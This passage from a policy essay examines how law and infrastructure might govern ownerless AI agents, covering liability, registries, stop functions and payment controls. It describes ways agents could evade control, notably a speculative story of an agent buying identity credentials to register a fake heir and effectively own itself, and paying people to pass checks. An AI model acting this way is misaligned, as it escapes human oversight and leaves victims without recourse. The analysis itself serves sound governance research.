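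Liability is easy to justify for a person who takes half of the transfer fees, but harder for the company that published the open-weight model or the people who store the agent's backups. They also helped, but they may know nothing about the harm. Making them pay would discourage a great deal of harmless activity. Liability also does little to deter anonymous developers.

| Proposal | Does it provide somebody to pay? | Can it stop the agent? |
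|---|---|---|
| Limited personality with insurance | Yes, up to the insured amount | Only if suppliers refuse uninsured agents |
| Company with no members | Only from the company's own assets | No |
| Algorithmic corporation | Yes, if the agent is registered and the company or its owners can pay | Only if its money and computers are within a court's reach |
| Continuing liability | Yes, if victims can find the people | No, but it discourages people from launching agents they can't stop |

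Werbach's *Agents, Inc* lists what the law needs to deal with harm caused by an agent: a way to identify those responsible, trace the cause and establish who authorised the act, and, for financial or risky activities, money to settle claims. None of the four proposals provides all of this for every agent, so a workable law would probably combine several. Compulsory insurance and continuing liability work well together because insurance pays when the developer has disappeared, and liability gives the developer a reason to buy insurance.

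### The orphaned agent

The hardest case for all of them is an agent that has lost its principal. Hu and Fangting call such an agent feral, and Hu and Rong call it orphaned. Suppose the money-transfer agent's owner dies, the only copy of the owner's key is lost, and 15 years later the agent misdirects the $20,000. By then the heirs have divided the estate. They never ran the agent and may not know it exists.

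Continuing liability doesn't help, because the owner is dead and the heirs did nothing wrong. An A-corp would do better, since its shares would pass to someone identified in the public record, but that person still couldn't stop an agent whose key was gone. Insurance would work as long as the agent paid its premiums. A large bond deposited at launch may be the most dependable source of compensation because it doesn't rely on anyone's later cooperation, but a single serious accident could use it up.

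An owner might also leave an agent without an owner on purpose. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* raises the question of who would answer for an agent that carries out a person's will after that person "can no longer consent, repent, or be held to account". In that design, the person can choose in advance how the agent may be shut down, but no court can add another way later. Common-law judges faced a similar problem with trusts and limited how long they could last so that the dead couldn't control property forever. A time limit would suit such agents too, but their developers would have to build it in before launch.

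### An inheritance rule from 2035

Hu and Fangting explore one possible remedy through speculative design, which uses invented objects to examine possible futures. They wrote ERC-42424, a fictional Ethereum standard dated 20 February 2035 and laid out like a real one. It requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir.

When an owner dies, a registry records the death and the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few of them vote, the agent passes to a commons that people govern together.

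Hu and Fangting borrow the word "feral" from domestic animals that have gone wild. The owner of a domestic animal answers for the damage it does, but nobody answers for the same damage by a feral animal. Feral animals needn't be defective to cause harm. Free-ranging cats kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in the United States because they are good hunters. The law punishes owners who abandon their pets, allows the killing of feral pigs and protects wild mustangs. ERC-42424 corresponds to the rule against abandonment. The comparison is weaker for pest control, because the authorities can shoot a feral pig but may have no way to shut down an agent.

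Hu and Fangting then attack their own standard in a game they played with the help of language models. In the game, thieves bribe witnesses to register a living owner as dead, then take over the owner's agents. An heir who wants a valuable agent also has a reason to kill its owner. Hu and Fangting respond by requiring several independent witnesses, who lose a deposit if they lie, and a waiting period in which an owner who is still alive can object.

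In the story's last attack, an agent appears to obey the rule. It buys identity credentials on a grey market, hires people to take the biometric tests, and registers the resulting "person" as its heir. When its real owner dies, this heir claims the agent, which now in effect owns itself. A baffled official reports that attempts to arrange a meeting with the owner have failed.

Stricter identity checks don't solve the problem, because the more a verified identity allows its holder to do, the more a false one is worth. An identity check also shows only that a human being took a test, while the rule is meant to ensure that somebody knows about the agent, can correct it and will answer for it. A real person could still be a useless owner if the agent paid them to sign forms. Requiring owners to prove once a year that they can pause their agents wouldn't help much either, since an agent could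 pay somebody to press the button.

The story isn't evidence that an agent could do all this today. The police might also find the people the agent hires. But each of them might know only their own small task, and none of them could stop the agent.

A simpler weakness of ERC-42424, which Hu and Fangting acknowledge, is that nobody has to follow it on a permissionless blockchain. An agent without an owner can ignore the standard and keep operating unless the services it depends on refuse to deal with agents that don't comply.

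## Rules built into the infrastructure

Hu and Rong argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that when nobody is able to carry out an order, the rules have to be built into the systems an agent uses.

### Barriers instead of orders

Hu and Rong argue that most AI regulation, including rules that look technical, resembles a speed limit, which works only if drivers read the sign and slow down. A concrete barrier between two lanes, by contrast, stops a car even if the driver is asleep. Under a law that requires "privacy by design", a developer must still build the protections and is punished for not doing so. If an agent has no owner, there may be nobody to instruct.

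A rule in a protocol prevents violations instead of punishing them. Validators reject a payment with an invalid signature, whoever sent it. Hu and Rong borrow the philosopher John Searle's distinction between rules that regulate an existing activity, such as driving, and rules that define one, such as chess. Moving a rook diagonally, for example, doesn't count as a move in chess.

One example is ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for jobs between agents. The customer pays into a smart contract, the worker delivers, and an evaluator has to confirm the work before the contract releases the money. Developers can add further rules, such as one that blocks funding for a job if the worker's reputation score is too low.

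Hu and Rong seem to overstate what ERC-8183 can do when they present it as a response to the incapacitation gap. Withholding a payment doesn't stop the agent's program, and the agent can look for customers who pay by ordinary transfer. One operator could also control the customer, the worker and the evaluator. Hu and Rong concede that such standards govern only the agents that use them. A barrier therefore helps only if it blocks access to something the agent can't get elsewhere.

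### Four conditions for legitimate rules

Building codes require fire exits, and legislatures authorise the codes. Nobody elected the developers of a blockchain or the designers of an enclave. Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions that rules in a protocol should meet:

- Legitimacy: the people who choose the rules have some recognised authority to do so.
- Contestability: people can challenge and revise the rules, for example through an upgrade process or an expiry date.
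- Transparency: the public can read in plain language what the rules do and what they sacrifice, because published code alone isn't enough.
- Non-domination: nobody can use control of the system to exercise arbitrary power over others.

They acknowledge that no existing proposal meets all four. Votes by token holders do poorly on legitimacy, since rich holders have more votes, few holders take part, and people without tokens have no say. If Akash's token holders voted on which agents its hosts may serve, the victims of a fraudulent agent would have no vote unless they owned AKT.

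A firm barrier is also hard to make contestable. The owners of profitable agents can lobby to weaken any rule that people can revise, but if nobody can revise a rule, a mistake in it lasts as long as the blockchain does. And developers have to install a barrier before agents depend on the system, when they know least about what those agents will do.

### Will the builders cooperate, and will the agents stay?

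Hu and Rong's argument is weakest where it assumes that protocol builders will adopt the constraints and that agents won't move to systems without them. Hu and Rong call such moves "enforcement migration" and list them among the main risks of their approach. They reply that regulators would at least deal with a fairly small number of builders instead of countless anonymous owners.

This argument is persuasive when applied to some builders. A handful of companies make the processors that contain enclaves, and two companies issue most stablecoins. US law requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens, which shows that a government can make a company build in a constraint. The argument is much less persuasive when applied to the people who rent out spare machines or validate Ethereum's blocks. They live in many countries, and a few who refuse to cooperate can keep an agent supplied.

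Akash, a compute market, had 58 providers in early 2026. If 95 per cent of them refused unregistered agents, about three would still accept them. That would be enough for an agent that needs one small server, but probably not for one that needs 16 H100s.

The remaining hosts could also charge more. The planning-notice agent described earlier pays about four dollars a day for its server and storage and makes a profit of 75 cents. If the hosts that accept unregistered agents charged 20 per cent more, the extra 80 cents would turn its profit into a loss. A barrier can therefore work even if some hosts don't adopt it, but it works best against agents with thin profits. The higher price would barely reduce the profit of an agent that steals 500 dollars a day.

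Competition between markets weakens the premise further. A market that adopts strict rules loses business to one that doesn't, so few will volunteer to go first. Hu and Rong accept that somebody still has to put pressure on the builders. Their proposal redirects ordinary regulation toward those builders, because there is more likely to be a person among them who can comply.

### Seven instruments

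| Instrument | Who has to adopt it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for buyers of computing power | Cloud companies, compute markets and individual hosts | Ordinary clouds rely largely on payment details; Akash's ordering process has no check |
| Agent identifiers and registries | Agents, and services willing to refuse unregistered ones | Voluntary, with standards still in draft |
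| Circuit breakers | Exchanges, wallet companies and authors of smart contracts | Routine on stock exchanges, optional on blockchains |
| Deposits forfeited on misconduct | The markets where agents work | Routine for validators, mostly proposals for agents |
| Proof of personhood | Services that want a human behind each account | In use, but voluntary and restricted in some countries |
| Enclaves with an agreed stop function | Key services or chipmakers | Possible with existing tools, but not a general requirement |
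| Separate agent economies | Regulators, banks and trading platforms | A research proposal |

**Identity checks for compute.** A host would ask for a passport or company registration before renting out a machine, much as a bank does before opening an account. Checking every small server order would burden millions of harmless customers, so a rule might cover only large orders. An agent could evade the threshold by splitting its order, but this is difficult if it runs a very large model, because the GPUs need fast links to each other. An agent running a small model on a home computer would avoid the check entirely. The check also identifies only whoever placed the order, so a developer could pass it, start the agent and disappear.

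**Identifiers and registries.** *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes ETHOS, the most ambitious of the proposed registries. ETHOS would record every AI agent in the world on a blockchain and sort agents into four tiers by their autonomy, the complexity of their decisions, their adaptability and their potential impact.

| ETHOS tier | Example | Treatment |
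|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Mass surveillance | A ban, with severe penalties |
| High | Medical diagnosis or financial management | Audits and continuous monitoring |
| Moderate | Customer service | Disclosure to users, privacy rules and bias checks |
| Minimal | Personal assistants | Self-certification |

ETHOS would record an agent's compliance in "soulbound" tokens, which nobody can transfer to another address. The scheme also includes zero-knowledge proofs to protect private data, a decentralised system for settling disputes, and compulsory insurance.

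A soulbound token stops an agent from selling its good record, unless the agent sells its private key too, but an agent with a bad record can still abandon its address and start a clean record at a new one. The tiers are hard to apply to agents that change jobs, since a personal assistant that starts managing its owner's savings moves from the lowest tier to the second highest. The ban relies on penalties, so it needs a person to punish. Allen and colleagues report that there has not yet been real adoption of this kind of decentralised governance in mainstream AI.

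**Circuit breakers.** US stock exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 and 20 per cent. A smart contract can likewise stop paying out when withdrawals exceed a set amount in an hour. The pause gives people time to investigate, and it works even if nobody knows who owns the agent. An attacker who knows the limit can stay just below it, or trip the breaker to freeze a competitor.

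False alarms would be common because harmful agents are presumably rare. Suppose a million honest agents each have a one in a thousand chance of tripping a circuit breaker on a given day, and ten harmful agents always trip it. The breaker would pause about 1,010 agents that day, and 99 per cent of them would be honest. An automatic pause is therefore reasonable only if it is short and easy to reverse.

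**Forfeitable deposits.** Many blockchains take part of a validator's deposit if the validator cheats, and a market could treat agents the same way. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a system that separates three jobs. Smart contracts set the rules for a task, agents carry it out inside attested enclaves, and independent reviewers check the result before anyone can use it. Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", and agents that break the rules lose their deposits. Ruan works for the foundation behind NETX, the token the system would use. The paper illustrates the design with a case study instead of a working deployment.

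A deposit deters a calculating agent only if the chance of losing it multiplied by its size is greater than the gain from cheating. If an agent can gain 500 dollars by cheating and has a one in five chance of being caught, the deposit must be more than 2,500 dollars. Locking up that much costs an honest agent about 125 dollars a year at 5 per cent interest, nearly half the annual profit of the planning-notice agent. The gains from cheating may be large. Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4 per cent of agents became deceptive during crises and built up wealth 234 per cent faster than honest ones.

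Deposits fit Hu and Rong's argument poorly because the threat of losing a deposit works only on an agent that understands the threat and wants to keep its money. If an attacker tricks an agent, the agent will lose its deposit without having weighed the risk.

**Proof of personhood.** World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises and issues each person one digital credential. The holder can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they are a unique human without giving a name. If a compute market let each person sponsor up to ten agents, a lineage of 1,000 copies would need at least 100 sponsors. But people can rent out their credentials, as they do in Hu and Fangting's story about ERC-42424. Regulators can also order the scanning to stop, as Spain's data protection authority did in March 2024.

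**Enclaves with a stop function.** A key service like dstack's could release keys only to software that includes an agreed way to shut it down. A hostile host might block a stop message, so it would be safer to have the agent shut down unless it receives a signed renewal every week. The host can't forge a renewal, though the enclave would need a clock that the host can't turn back. An agent whose owner has died would also stop unless somebody took responsibility for renewing it.

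A developer could avoid the requirement by using a different key service, unless chipmakers enforced the requirement themselves. In a partial precedent, early versions of Intel's SGX would run a finished enclave only if Intel had approved its developer, though Intel later let the owners of some machines make that decision. A chipmaker's rule would not affect agents that run outside enclaves, and someone with a stolen attestation key could imitate an approved machine.

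**Separate agent economies.** Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025 that agents could trade in a "sandbox economy" whose boundary with the human economy people can make more or less permeable. Agents might pay each other in tokens that only certain exchanges convert into dollars, up to $1,000 a day for each agent. An agent that cheated others out of $50,000 worth of tokens would need 50 days to cash out, which would give investigators time to act. But the agent could get around the limit by selling its private key to an outsider for cash. An agent could also hire people inside the sandbox to do things outside it. A tighter boundary would also give everyone less reason to use the sandbox instead of an open blockchain.

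### Governing agents through the payment system

Denton argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that payments are a better place than most for such controls. Denton works in payments at the Bank of England, and the Bank's staff blog published the piece as a personal view, not Bank policy.

According to this argument, money makes an agent far more capable because the agent can use it to hire people, buy computing power and advertise. Money is also easy to measure, and most of it passes through a small number of banks, card networks and payment companies, which already watch for money laundering and block people under sanctions. If agents come to depend on these companies, cutting off their access would work as a "de facto 'kill switch'".

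Denton suggests five possible rules:

- Owners register wallets that agents control.
- Payment companies manage more closely how software connects to them.
- Agents' wallets have limits on what they can buy or how much they can spend.
- Payment companies flag unusual payments by agents and refer them to somebody.
- Authorities prepare in advance to cut off agents in high-risk situations.

People would keep their current financial freedom, and regulators could relax the rules for agents if fears about them proved exaggerated. This approach is therefore easier to reverse than a constraint in an unalterable protocol, so it does better on contestability. Limits would also catch ordinary mistakes, such as a case Denton mentions in which a journalist's OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation.

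Cryptocurrency is the obvious way around these rules. Denton replies that most of the economy still uses ordinary money, so regulators can watch the points where people exchange tokens for it, and that a few companies tend to dominate even decentralised networks. The second point has held up well so far, since nearly all x402 payments use one company's stablecoin, but it would be much weaker if agents responded to the rules by moving to ether. Denton also claims that an agent without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale, which doesn't account for agents that steal what they need, such as the self-spreading models in laboratory tests.

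AESP applies similar limits to a single wallet instead of the whole payment system. Wang designed it so that an agent is "economically capable but never economically sovereign". The private key, the spending rules and the record of past payments sit in a separate process that the agent can't alter. The agent can request payments from that process, which signs only what it has read and checked. The owner can also freeze the agent, which cancels its pending requests and blocks new ones even after a restart.

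Wang has run 208 software tests, but these check only that the code follows the design. The design is meant to add less than a fifth of a second to a typical payment.

The planned security test would be fairly easy to pass. It uses 1,000 simulated attacks, of which about 950 break at least one of the limits that AESP checks. Software that applied its own limits correctly would catch all 950 and exceed Wang's 90 per cent target. The 500 legitimate payments all obey the limits, so they should cause few false alarms. The remaining 50 or so attacks are more informative because each payment in them passes every check. With the test's limits of 100 units per payment and 500 per day, for example, a thief could use up the daily budget with five permitted payments in a few minutes.

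AESP also depends on the owner being able to respond. If nobody answers a request for approval within 30 minutes, the request expires. If the owner died, the agent could keep making routine payments within its limits, since those need no approval, and nobody could freeze it.

### The Data Act's off switch

European law already requires an off switch for one kind of smart contract, the kind that carries out agreements to share data. Article 36 of the EU's Data Act has applied to these contracts since September 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they must have strong access controls, a safe way to terminate or interrupt them, an archive of their transactions and code, and terms that match the underlying agreement. If a tractor maker sold its machines' data through a smart contract, for example, somebody would have to be able to stop further sales.

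The rule doesn't cover AI agents as such, or contracts that hold savings or trade tokens. It applies to vendors and to businesses that deploy contracts for others, so it would be hard to enforce against an agent that wrote and published a contract by itself.

Article 36 may not last, because the European Commission proposed deleting it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft dated 29 May, repeats the Commission's reasons, which are that terms such as "robustness" are unclear, that there are no agreed technical standards, and that a termination mechanism is "potentially incompatible" with public blockchains. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, says the next draft kept this part of the text unchanged except on trade secrets.

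In the European Parliament *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs*, Benifei (2026) opposed deleting the rule. Benifei accepted that it needed clarifying but warned that removing it would leave automated data sharing without minimum safeguards.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and that none of the package's data provisions become law until the two agree. Article 36 therefore remained law through 2026, but its future is uncertain.

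The Commission's point about blockchains is only partly right. A contract on a public blockchain can contain a pause function, as the contracts behind the main stablecoins do. Article 36 rules out contracts that nobody can stop. Deleting the article for that reason would change the law to suit the infrastructure, the reverse of what Hu and Rong recommend.

### Other rules and standards

Legal requirements for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities have made little progress. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some who train powerful AI models. It had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025, and the proposal would not have required checks on American customers. The EU's AI Act bases stricter duties for some models on the computing power used to train them, but it doesn't require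 cloud companies to identify their customers.

Rules for crypto companies are much further along. Exchanges in the United States and the EU have to identify their customers. EU rules also make crypto companies collect the sender's and recipient's names for a transfer. When a customer moves more than 1,000 euros to or from their own self-custody wallet, the company has to verify that the customer controls it. From July 2027 the EU will also ban crypto companies from offering anonymous accounts. None of these rules apply to a payment between two self-custody wallets, and the EU's main crypto law exempts services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary.

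Governments have mostly addressed AI agents through voluntary guidance. In January 2026 Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor agents, and tell users their responsibilities. In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents.

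Singapore's advice would prevent many accidents, but it is written for organisations that deploy agents and want to control them. NIST's work may matter more for ownerless agents in the long run. If hosts, payment companies and websites all adopted the same way of identifying agents, they could easily refuse unidentified ones. They would still need a reason to, which a voluntary standard doesn't provide.

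### What the barriers would cost everyone else

A register that links agents' wallets to their owners would seriously threaten privacy. Anyone with access to it could use the public payment records to see what a person's agent had bought, including medical advice or banned books. Zero-knowledge proofs could help by showing that an agent has a registered owner without revealing who the owner is. Somebody would still need the power to identify the owner after a fraud, and that person could misuse the power or have the data stolen.

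Identity checks also exclude people. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Many who do have it live under governments they have good reason to fear. Large deposits exclude people with little money. Criminals can usually buy an identity or borrow a deposit, so a badly designed check may keep out more honest users than dishonest ones.

Hu and Rong worry most about the power these rules give to gatekeepers. A chipmaker that approves enclave software, or a key service that approves stop functions, would decide which agents can exist. They point out that such companies are often less accountable to the public than the regulators they would replace. A gatekeeper could also favour its own products. For example, a company that sold agents and ran the registry that all agents needed could delay its competitors' applications for months.

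A stop function can also be misused. If one key can stop 10,000 agents, stealing it is worth far more than stealing the key to any single wallet. A thief could bet that the price of the agents' tokens will fall and then stop all the agents. A government could use the same key to stop an agent that translates banned news.

One way to limit the abuse is to make stopping an agent easy but temporary. A small group could pause an agent for three days, after which it would start again unless a larger and more varied group had reviewed the evidence and voted to keep it stopped. The rules could also forbid a second pause on the same evidence. This would limit a corrupt official or a thief to a few days' damage, but a harmful agent would also start again if the larger group failed to agree in time.
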